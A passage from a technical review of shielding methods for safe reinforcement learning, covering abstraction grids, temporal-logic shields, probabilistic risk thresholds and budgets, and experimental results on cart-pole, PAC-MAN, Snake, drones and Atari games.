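
The third system is a cart that has to balance a pole by pushing left or right every 0.02 seconds. The pole may lean by at most 0.2095 radians, or 12 degrees. Brorholt and colleagues knew of no conserved quantity that would help, so they derived a coordinate map from a safety game that failed. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the full computation marks every cell as unsafe, so they stopped it after three rounds. The remaining cells were guaranteed safe for only three steps, but they already showed roughly the right shape, a curved band across the plane of angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$ in which a pole that leans further has to be swinging back faster.

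They then fitted a cubic polynomial to the middle of the band and used the distance from that curve as the new second coordinate:

$$z = \omega + 141.7\,\theta^3 + 4.55\,\theta.$$

This straightens the band. In the new coordinates, 400 cells are enough for a working shield, while a grid of 400 cells in the old ones had failed. A poor fit can at worst make the shield too strict, not unsafe, because the soundness result holds for any invertible map. However, the gain here was only a quarter of a second, and people still decided when to stop the game and what kind of curve to fit. The researchers leave a systematic version of this procedure to future work.

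The better-fitting shields also improved the agents trained under them. The satellite scored 1.50 with the polar shield and 1.12 with no shield, but only 0.79 with the old shield, because that shield was too restrictive. The ball needed slightly fewer hits under the energy shield than under the old one. The satellite and ball agents themselves did worse when trained in the new coordinates than in the original ones.

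### Small cells only where they matter

Instead of changing coordinates, a designer can use small cells only where they are needed. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, lay several grids over the same space. Each grid doubles both the cell width and the time between decisions of the next finer one.

The program computes transitions only as needed, as *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) describes. It starts with the coarsest grid and finds the cells from which the agent can stay safe for one step. It passes the remaining states to the next finer grid and computes transitions only for those. States that fail even on the finest grid count as unsafe from then on, and the program starts another round on the coarsest grid. It stops when a round changes nothing.

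An earlier version of the method finished solving the game on the coarsest grid before moving to finer ones, so it kept large cells only where the agent could stay safe using large cells alone. In a test with a point circling among obstacles, it kept only a small region of large cells. The current version takes one step per grid, so it can also keep large cells from which the agent stays safe by moving into small ones nearby. In the same test, large cells covered almost the whole winning region, with small ones around the obstacles and at the outer boundary, and the computation took half as long. The winning region is always at least as large as the one from the finest grid alone.

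The engineer has to supply the equations of motion, a bound on disturbances, the size of the smallest cells, the shortest time between decisions and the number of grids. The number of grids matters because very large cells may never be winning. In a test with a voltage converter, an eighth grid was too coarse to contribute anything.

The guarantee also covers only the moments when the agent decides. With six grids, the longest interval between decisions is 32 times the shortest, and the engineer has to make sure the system stays safe in between. With layers, a system can still cross the cells at an angle, but Brorholt and colleagues point out that layers can be combined with a change of coordinates.

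### Letting the rule define the blocks

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, write the safety specification in an extension of linear temporal logic that allows comparisons between numbers. These comparisons, rather than a grid, divide the infinitely many values into finitely many classes.

In one example, the environment picks an integer $x$ at each step and the agent answers with an integer $y$. If $x < 10$, the agent's next number must be above 9. If $x \ge 10$, its current number must not exceed $x$. The rule uses three comparisons: $x < 10$, $y > 9$ and $y \le x$. Two values of $x$ are equivalent if they let the agent produce the same combinations of true and false. The integers therefore fall into three groups, which are 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. A program can solve the resulting finite game, which the agent can win by always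 answering 10.

At run time, the shield translates the winning moves back into numbers. Suppose the environment plays 5 and then 10, and the agent answers 11. Because of the 5, the answer must be above 9, and because of the 10, it must be at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10. When several numbers are safe, the shield can pick the one closest to the agent's choice. On 13 specifications from earlier work, computing a replacement took about 0.16 milliseconds on average.

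The program can save time by ignoring some of the environment's weaker moves. In the example, it can treat every $x$ below 10 as 9, the hardest case for the agent. The shield remains correct but blocks some safe answers, so leaving out classes has much the same effect as using a coarser grid.

The engineer must write a specification in a theory for which an algorithm can decide the necessary questions, such as integer arithmetic with addition, but doesn't have to choose a cell size. The specification must also include every fact about the environment that the shield depends on. In the example, the environment may pick any $x$ at any time. A ball can't jump from one height to another, so its specification needs a formula that links each value to the previous one. If such links are unrestricted, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a shield exists.

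### Actions from a continuous range

The games so far have a short list of actions. A robot may be able to turn by any angle and drive any distance up to some maximum, so its shield can't list the safe actions. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the logic of Rodríguez and colleagues to this case. They avoid the problem with linked values by requiring that the current state and action fully determine the parts of the next state that the rule mentions.

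Before the robot runs, a program checks that the rules are realizable. Kim and colleagues use this term to mean that, for every sensor reading and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules. At run time, the shield keeps the agent's action if it satisfies the rules and otherwise looks for the closest action that does.

In their main test, a robot must reach a target among unknown obstacles, using 23 distance readings. One rule forbids turning right if certain readings are too low, and another limits how far the robot may drive forward. With these rules alone, the robot can end up swinging back and forth in front of an obstacle, so the researchers added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same position. To compare actions, they divided their range into cells.

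The added rule can forbid too many actions. With a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest division of actions, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same memory and the finest division, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the check showed that it could, which testing alone would have missed.

With a set of rules that did pass the check, the best-trained agent's collision rate fell from 3% to 0, and its success rate rose from 87% to 92%. Without its distance readings, the same agent crashed in 78% of runs, but the shield, which still had the readings, reduced this to 1%. The remaining crashes happened because an obstacle can fit between two of the sensor's beams. The check had shown that the robot could always obey the rules, but a robot that obeys them can still hit something the sensor doesn't detect.

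The engineer specifies the part of the robot's motion that matters for safety, the rules, and the range of possible inputs. Kim and colleagues describe the difficulty of finding rules that are both reasonable and realizable as a key limitation. For systems with momentum, finding them can amount to solving the game by hand. The car near the cliff would fail the check if its only rule were to stay on solid ground, because in some states no action is certain to keep it there. The engineer would have to exclude the dangerous states from the inputs and write the stopping distances into the rules. The check can also reject rules because of states that a shielded robot would never reach.

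## PAC-MAN and drones with probabilities in place of worst cases

So far, every shield has come from a game in which the environment can always choose the worst outcome. Such a game is useless when a disaster is always possible but hardly ever happens. Suppose the brakes of the car near the cliff fail once in a million attempts, and a failure leaves the car's speed unchanged. In the game, the environment can make the brakes fail at every step until the car goes over the edge. Every state in which the car is moving is then dangerous, so the shield never lets a parked car start.

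*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives sensors and actuators as typical examples. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, but allowing them to fail at any time leaves no useful shield. The alternative is to restore the probabilities to the model and set a limit on the risk.

### The least risk within h steps

The model is now the MDP itself, in which action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Let $x_h(s)$ be the least probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps of $s$, if the agent always acts as safely as it can. For an unsafe state it is 1. For any other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

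$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum is the risk of action $a$. A shield with threshold $\varepsilon$ allows the action if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s') \le \varepsilon.$$

A program computes these values for $h = 1$, then $h = 2$ and so on, in time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$.

Let the car slip with probability 0.1 at each step. At $(2,2)$ it brakes and stops short of the edge unless it slips, so the risk is 0.1. At $(5,3)$ braking leads to $(3,2)$, which has no risk, or after a slip to $(2,2)$, so the risk is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. At $(4,3)$ braking leads to $(2,2)$, or after a slip to $(1,2)$, where the car is certain to go over. That makes $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$. These values give the risk of accelerating from speed 2 to speed 3:

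| Distance before accelerating | Next state without a slip | Next state after a slip | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (7,3) | (6,3) | 0 |
| 9 | (6,3) | (5,3) | 0.001 |
| 8 | (5,3) | (4,3) | 0.028 |
| 7 | (4,3) | (3,3) | 0.271 |
| 6 | (3,3) | (2,3) | 1 |

The worst-case shield lets the car accelerate only at $d = 10$. A shield with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ also allows it at 9 and 8.

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the rule is the same as the worst-case game, except that it covers only the next $h$ steps, like the two-step check in the first section.

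A longer horizon catches more dangers, but an infinite one often makes the threshold useless. An event with a fixed small chance at every step eventually happens with probability 1, so every action would have a risk of 1. The review suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

Under the threshold rule, an allowed action can also lead to a state with no allowed actions, which cannot happen in the winning region. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the car may accelerate at $d = 8$, slip, and end up at $(4,3)$, where even braking has a risk of 0.19, so no action is allowed. The designer has to add a fallback, such as taking the least risky action.

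### PAC-MAN without the dots

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) tests its shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Each dot adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The game ends with a bonus of 500 if the player has eaten all the dots, or a penalty of 500 if a ghost catches it. The shield only has to keep the player from being caught.

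The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player, so the researchers left them out of the shield's model. Each dot is either present or eaten, so $n$ dots multiply the number of states by $2^n$. Leaving them out shrank the model of one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$. This abstraction doesn't make the shield less accurate as long as the ghosts ignore the dots, because the merged states differ only in their dots and have the same risk. In the car example, by contrast, merging distances put safe and dangerous states in the same block.

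The model also needs the probabilities of the ghosts' moves. Jansen and colleagues estimated them by watching each ghost in small mazes. They assumed that a ghost reacts only to the player's rough position, for example whether the player is near or far and in which direction, and they called each such position a zone. If $n(e,c)$ is the number of times a ghost took corridor $e$ while the player was in zone $c$, the estimated probability is

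$$\frac{n(e,c)}{\sum_{e'} n(e',c)},$$

where the sum runs over all corridors that the ghost could have taken. The zones reduce the amount of data needed and make the estimates usable in other mazes. However, the shield treats the estimates as exact. If a ghost never made a certain move during the observations, the move gets probability 0, which amounts to a missing transition.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold. If the safest action in a state has risk $r_{\min}$, the shield allows every action whose risk $r$ satisfies

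$$\delta \cdot r \le r_{\min}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the shield needs no fallback. But the rule permits more risk as the safest action becomes riskier. If some action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any, however small. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, the rule allows even an action certain to end in capture. The PAC-MAN shield also temporarily lowered $\delta$ whenever the player stopped making progress, so its results don't correspond to one fixed level of risk.

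A model with $10^{12}$ states is still too big to analyse whole, so the researchers looked only 10 steps ahead, analysed each decision separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. This left many small models of about a million states each. They also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the risks were independent. That can make a position look safer than it is, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

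These are the results over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 min | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 min | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 h 1 min | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5 h 32 min | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but the shielded agent still never won in the largest one. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep the agent from being surrounded. The unshielded agent is also a weak baseline, a simple learner that used only three features of the game and won 4% of its games against a single ghost. A stronger agent might gain much less from the shield.

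In a second experiment, a forklift in a warehouse fetches packages and brings them to the exit while other forklifts get in its way. The model leaves out the packages, just as it leaves out the dots in PAC-MAN. The researchers shielded only the crossings closest to the exit, where the traffic is heaviest:

| Crossings shielded | Average score | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −28 | 31% |
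| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. So a designer who knows where collisions are likely can save most of the computation.

### Computing the shield on the way to the next crossing

Most of the states that the PAC-MAN shield analysed in those five and a half hours probably never came up in play. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, avoid this by computing the risks during the run. Their method suits agents that don't have to decide at every step. A robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end, and the shield can use this time to prepare the next decision:

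1. It builds a small MDP that starts at the current state. Until the agent reaches the next crossing, only the other agents make choices in it.
2. It extends this MDP by $h$ steps beyond the crossing.
3. For each corridor that the agent could take next, it computes the least risk, averaged over the places where the other agents might be by then.
4. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

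The average can be misleading if another agent does something unlikely, so if there is time, the shield repeats the computation as soon as another agent has chosen which way to go.

One test used a version of the computer game Snake in which two snakes compete for apples and lose if they crash. Across 200 computations, looking up to 17 steps beyond the crossing always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took under a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the average exceeded 10 seconds at close to 30 steps. The snakes' length hardly affected the time, although longer snakes can lie in vastly more positions.

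With a horizon of 15, a shielded agent had no collisions during training. It then won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent without a shield.

The computation isn't guaranteed to finish before the agent arrives. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the paper, therefore recommends the method only where the agent can wait if necessary. That includes a service robot that can stop at a crossing but rules out a car travelling at 100 km/h.

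The 2022 paper also asks whether an agent trained with a shield learns to be safe without it. The researchers trained a neural network to play Snake with rewards that encouraged it to cut off its opponent. In some runs, the shield also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every action that it blocked. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
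|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalties, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield and penalties, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

The agents trained with a shield did worst when they played without one. They had rarely or never experienced a crash, and the penalties only partly made up for this. The researchers suspect that a penalty for an action that might lead to a crash several steps later is harder to learn from than the crash itself. With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well and none lost through a collision. For the bouncing ball, by contrast, training with the shield was clearly better than adding it later.

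### A hostile drone and a windy one

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates both kinds of shield on a delivery drone. The worst-case shield from the first section prevents every collision with a hostile second drone, because the grid leaves the agent enough room to escape no matter what the other drone does.

In the other demonstration, a drone must avoid hitting buildings in windy conditions. At each step, there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone in a direction that depends on the cell. The shields look 20 steps ahead and use thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

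Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings, a little farther from the walls. Agents with lower thresholds crashed fewer times during training. The agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one allowed none.

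A threshold of 0.05 might seem to mean that at most 5% of flights end in a crash. However, it doesn't guarantee that.

### How an agent can keep to the limit at every step and still exceed it

The review explains the problem using an agent that chooses between two actions, A and B. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and every policy that takes B at most once meets this limit. Suppose, for instance, that B leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 each time and A carries no risk.

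At the first step, the shield computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes B and then acts as safely as possible. This probability is 0.1, so the shield allows B. If nothing goes wrong, the probability is still 0.1 at the second step, and the shield allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times reaches an unsafe state with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. The shield's calculation assumes that the agent will act safely from the next step on, but the shield doesn't enforce this.

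A shield could instead keep track of whether the agent has already taken B. The review calls this approach conservative and hard to compute, and objects that it restricts an agent because of risks it has already survived. Blocking B altogether works here because A is always available, but in other MDPs this approach can leave the agent with no action even though safe policies exist. The review therefore uses the rule that checks each step separately, even though it acknowledges that an agent can then exceed the overall limit.

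The worst-case game doesn't have this problem because it allows only actions with no risk, so no risk accumulates over a sequence of them.

### A budget for the whole run

A paper from June 2026 solves the problem for a single run. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed threshold with a budget, extending an earlier method for MDPs with known probabilities. The budget starts at $p$, the highest acceptable probability of a violation over the entire run. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every state that might come next. If the current budget is $y$, the shield requires

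$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y \quad\text{and}\quad v(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s',$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the least risk from $s'$ onwards, with no limit on the number of steps. For an unsafe state, $\beta$ is 1.

In the two-action example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, it reaches the unsafe state with probability 0.1. That state needs a budget of 1, so it uses up the whole starting budget. The other outcome gets a budget of 0, so the agent can never take B again. If the agent takes A first, it keeps its budget of 0.1 and can take B later.

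The budget also removes the need for a fallback. Suppose the car is at $d = 8$ and speed 2 with a budget of 0.03. To accelerate, it has to set aside at least 0.01 for $(5,3)$ and 0.19 for $(4,3)$, an average of $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.028$. If the car slips and lands at $(4,3)$, it has a budget of 0.19, which is exactly what braking requires. The fixed threshold of 0.03 allowed no action at $(4,3)$.

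The overall limit holds because the budget never increases on average from one step to the next. A run that reaches an unsafe state ends with a budget of 1. If more than a fraction $p$ of runs reached one, the average budget would end above its starting value of $p$.

The agent may also choose at random between actions, in which case only the average cost has to fit the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, an agent with this shield can earn as much reward as the best safe policy, up to an error that is zero if $\beta$ is exact. So the shield is no stricter than the limit requires. It counts risks that the agent has already survived, which the review objected to, but a limit on the whole run requires this, because an agent that took B again each time it survived would exceed the limit.

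The budget resets with every episode, so with $p = 0.01$, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may still cause about 100 violations. If a violation is nearly certain in the long run whatever the agent does, no shield exists unless the designer limits the rule to a fixed period.

### Probabilities known only from samples

The PAC-MAN shield treats estimated probabilities as exact, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an interval for each one. If a simulated car slips in 100 of 1,000 trials, the true probability of a slip lies between about 8% and 12%, with 95% confidence. The environment then becomes an opponent again, but it can only choose probabilities from the intervals. Accelerating at $d = 9$ goes wrong after three slips in a row, so the estimate of its risk rises from $0.1^3 = 0.001$ to about $0.12^3 \approx 0.0017$.

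If all the intervals contain the true values, the limit $p$ also holds in the real environment. In the experiments, the researchers make the intervals wide enough to give an overall confidence of 95% that they all do. But samples can't prove that a transition is impossible, because an outcome that never occurred in 1,000 trials might still have a small probability. The user therefore has to know in advance either which transitions exist or the smallest probability that any transition can have. If the user supplies the smallest probability, the program collects samples until the outcomes it has seen leave too little probability for another one. This is one of the few ways to deal with missing transitions that comes with a proof, but the proof depends on the user's value for the smallest probability.

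The user provides an abstraction map, which assigns every environment state to one of finitely many abstract states. The shield uses only the abstract state, the safety automaton and the remaining budget. The guarantee holds even if the environment has infinitely many states.

However, the theorem for unknown environments assumes that each abstract state and action have one true set of probabilities for the next state. Dropping the dots from PAC-MAN fits this assumption, because the ghosts move the same way with or without them, but merging the car's distances in pairs does not. At speed 3, a braking car reaches the block {1,2} with probability 0.1 from $d = 5$ and with probability 0 from $d = 6$. If all the samples for the block {5,6} came from $d = 6$, the intervals would be wrong however many samples there were. The intervals would have to cover every state in the block, and the sampling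 procedure includes no check that they do.

The result about rewards also requires that the history of abstract states and actions determine the full history. PAC-MAN meets this condition because the player's past positions determine which dots are left. The condition would fail if new dots appeared at random places.

The experiments use two versions each of three small environments, including PAC-MAN, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. A shield that treated the estimates as exact often broke the safety limit with few or moderately many samples. The shields with intervals stayed within the limit, and the agents using them earned more reward as the number of samples grew. In a slippery PAC-MAN maze, these shields couldn't be built from too few samples because no strategy was provably safe enough. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes for each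 of three training runs, which is too few to detect a risk of a few percent, so the case for the method rests on the proof. They also drew the samples from a simulator that they could start in any state, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the simulator is.

### What current tools offer

TempestPy, a Python library that Pranger and Könighofer published in June 2026, checks each step separately and doesn't keep a budget. It takes a model, a safety rule and a threshold. It computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, so the user can change the threshold later without recomputing the risks. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

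In one of the grid worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava, and slippery tiles push it off course with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but had accidents throughout training. A threshold of 0.01 at each step does not guarantee anything about the whole run, for the same reason as in the two-action example.

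The library can also model games in which some players choose the worst action for the agent, while slips and other chance events keep their probabilities. In a second grid world, the agent must avoid being caught by another figure that patrols a fixed route. The model ignores the route and treats this figure as an opponent. The threshold is 0, so repeated risks can't add up. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid its opponent effectively. The shield was stricter than the patrol required, but in this grid it still left a way to the goal.

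TempestPy stores every state of its model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this with a more compact representation.

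## Atari games searched through the emulator

An Atari game has far too many states for a tool like TempestPy to store, since the console's 128 bytes of memory can hold about $10^{308}$ different combinations of values. Writing a smaller model by hand would also be hard, because the rules of each game exist only as machine code. But the emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer, already calculates every next state exactly. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) used it as the model in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, so they only had to describe which states of each game are unsafe, not how the game works.

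### Labelling the unsafe states

The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for 30 games (31 according to the paper's introduction). Each property has a function that labels a state as safe or unsafe. In principle the function could read the console's memory, but they found it difficult to work out what the bytes mean, even for simple properties. They used three other sources:

- **The life counter.** For the property "don't lose lives", a state is unsafe if the counter has just gone down.
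- **The score.** In Boxing, the agent loses by knockout when its opponent lands 100 hits. It can't lose points in any other way, so the function adds up the lost points and reports a violation at 100.
- **The screen.** In Assault, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, which costs a life just as being shot does. To tell the two apart, the function has to examine the picture. Other functions of this kind track the positions of objects.

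Some properties require nearly perfect play, such as scoring a strike with every throw in Bowling. The paper calls others shallow, meaning that a safe way out always exists 10 frames or fewer before the violation. Overheating is shallow because the agent can prevent it by not firing, even in the last frame before it happens.

### What the agents did without a shield

Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven agents trained with five well-known learning algorithms. The games and agents were deterministic, so the only variation came from letting the game run for a different number of steps before the agent took over. With 30 such starts, each agent had only 30 possible runs, so the researchers followed each run to its end and checked every state.

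The agent satisfied the property in all 30 runs for only 72 of the 301 combinations of seven agents and 43 properties. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, including the one about overheating, and only 4 properties held for every agent. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but an agent could evidently score high without being very safe.

### Searching a few steps ahead

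The shield searches $H$ steps ahead before each action:

1. It runs the emulator forward from the current state, using the agent's own choices.
2. If no state along the way is unsafe, the agent's action stands.
3. Otherwise, the shield goes back to the current state and tries other sequences of actions.
4. It selects the action the agent likes best among those that begin at least one safe sequence of $H$ steps.
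5. If there is no safe sequence, the agent's original choice stands.

This search has no environment player because the emulator returns only one next state for each action, with the enemies' moves already included. The shield therefore needs to find one safe sequence of actions, rather than a safe response to every move the environment could make. This avoids the excessive caution of a worst-case game, but only if the game is deterministic. Researchers often set the emulator to repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25%. The game could then depart from the sequence the search found, and the shield would have to check both outcomes at every step.

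The researchers added the shield to two of the agents, DQN and IQN, with $H = 5$. Both then satisfied all the shallow properties without retraining. A depth of 3 was enough for the properties the researchers considered simple. The shield also prevented the remaining violations of some harder properties that an agent had satisfied in most of its runs. But with or without the shield, DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and IQN violated 21 in every run.

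### A miss that begins hundreds of frames earlier

One property for Bowling is that the ball must not miss all the pins. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins, so a five-step search at the time of the throw doesn't reach the miss, and the shield allows the throw. By the time the miss is within five steps, every sequence of actions leads to it, and the shield falls back on the agent's original choice.

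A search of depth $H$ is equivalent to stopping the safety game's backward computation after $H-1$ rounds, so it blocks an action only if the action can lead into $D_{H-1}$. For the car near the cliff, a depth of 3 gives the exact answer, because no state enters $D$ after the second round. A bouncing ball that can no longer reach 4 metres may take more than 90 decisions to stop bouncing, so the search would need to be that deep.

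Searching quickly becomes impossible as the depth $H$ grows, because $n$ actions allow up to $n^H$ sequences. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, which gives up to 5,832 sequences at a depth of 3 and about 1.9 million at a depth of 5. If each step covered four frames, looking 200 frames ahead in Bowling would take 50 steps and up to $10^{62}$ sequences. These are worst cases. Unsafe states are fairly rare, so the agent's own plan is usually safe and the shield only has to simulate $H$ steps. Still, Giacobbe and colleagues found that the computation required grew exponentially with the depth.

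If the game is solved in advance, the shield needs only one lookup per decision, however distant the danger. The emulator search needs no preparation but starts almost from scratch at every step. It is a good choice when the full graph is too large to store and the agent will visit only a tiny part of it. The search also requires an exact simulator that the shield can start from the agent's current state, which a robot on a real street doesn't have.

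### When a label is wrong

Even with a perfect emulator, the shield depends on its labels. Giacobbe and colleagues report that the functions that examine the screen took by far the most work and were the most error-prone.

If the function for Assault reads the wrong pixels and misses an overheated gun, the search treats the overheated states as safe and the shield allows the shot. The experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same function counts the violations. A false alarm makes the shield block harmless shots. If the function raises a false alarm on every sequence, the shield finds no safe sequence, so it keeps the agent's original choice and no longer prevents real overheating.

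Other shields, such as the one Alshiekh and colleagues built for Seaquest, read their labels from the simulator's internal state. A real submarine would need an oxygen gauge, which could be wrong or too coarse.

### Tracking the set of possible states

If an observation doesn't determine the state, the shield can keep a list of all the states the environment might be in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, call this set the belief support. After each action $a$ and observation $z$, the shield replaces the current set $B$ with

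$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \in T(s,a) \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } s' \text{ can produce } z \,\}.$$

The game then takes place on these sets, with the same rule for allowed actions as before. A set is winning only if the agent can stay safe starting from every state in it, without knowing which one it is actually in.

Suppose the car's distance sensor reports only pairs, such as "5 or 6". The earlier shield, which merged distances in pairs, had to treat "5 or 6" at speed 3 as dangerous because braking fails from 5. But if the car was at exactly $d = 10$ before it accelerated to speed 3, it must now be at 6 or 7, so the report "5 or 6" means it is at 6, which is safe. A shield that uses the previous position can therefore allow the acceleration, which the earlier shield never did. It still blocks the acceleration if the car might have been at either 9 or 10.

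The number of sets can be enormous, since even 37 states have about 137 billion subsets. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests computing a conservative shield that finds only some of the safe actions. Carr and colleagues use a method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which looks for a large winning region without listing every set. In six grid worlds, it took from 2 seconds for 37 states to 167 seconds for 5,976 states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to limit the size of the sets.

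As in the earlier games, the model may contain extra transitions but must not miss any. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, extra transitions can cause harm, because the model could then include a route to the goal that doesn't really exist. The sensor model must also be complete. If the sensor gives a reading that is impossible in the real state according to the model, the shield removes the real state from its set of possible states, and the guarantee no longer holds.

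In one of the grid worlds, an agent has to reach a door while a faster robot chases it. The agent sees only nearby cells but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point in a sample run, the robot could be in so many places that the shield blocks two directions. The agent then scans, which narrows down where the robot could be. The shield also lets the agent move freely when the uncertainty doesn't matter.

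Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes, each of which could contain at most one violation. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or by applying it less and less often. These are averages over the six grid worlds:

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
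| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In these grid worlds, agents that trained with a shield did better without it than agents that had never had one, whereas in Snake they did worse. One likely reason is that the unshielded agents often never found the rare rewards in the grid worlds, so they learned little. Telling the agent which states were possible, without a shield, helped it learn but didn't keep it safe.

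All this assumes that someone can list what each state might look like to the sensor, which nobody can do for a camera and a neural network. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that tests the network on labelled examples and makes it return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the shield allows only actions that are safe for every answer in the set, a perception error can make it allow an unsafe action only when the set omits the right answer. But if each set has a 95% chance of containing the right answer and errors are independent, the chance that every set in a 100-step run contains it is less than 1%. Larger sets are right more often but leave fewer actions, and according to the paper, the agent can get stuck in a state where the shield allows none.

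### Looking ahead in a learned model

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) and *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli use a world model to replace both the emulator needed for the search and the list of transitions needed to track possible states. The world model is a neural network that learns from experience to compress what the agent has seen into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and to predict how each action changes it. Training still requires labelled states, and they use the labels of Giacobbe and colleagues. The network learns to predict these labels, so the shield can work from the screen alone at run time.

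Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures of 15 steps each. In these simulations the agent follows its own policy, and the shield doesn't search for a safe sequence of actions. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the danger beyond the last simulated step, which extends the horizon to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. If at least 99% of the futures look safe, the agent takes its chosen action. Otherwise, a backup policy that has learned only to avoid violations takes over.

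The critic is meant to catch dangers like the one in Bowling. In the researchers' illustration, a robot that looks two cells ahead steps onto a conveyor belt, which carries it into a vat of acid. A critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous, but only after some bad experiences in which the robot falls into the acid or at least correctly imagines falling in.

The later paper compares agents with and without this shield over 10 million steps:

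| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 / 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 / 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 / 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 / 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 / 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97%, but thousands remained in every game. In Enduro, an older algorithm with no shield had only 108,000 violations. Each figure comes from a single run, so the scores in particular mean little. In the earlier paper, which used an older world model, the shielded agent's best Seaquest score was lower than the unshielded agent's.

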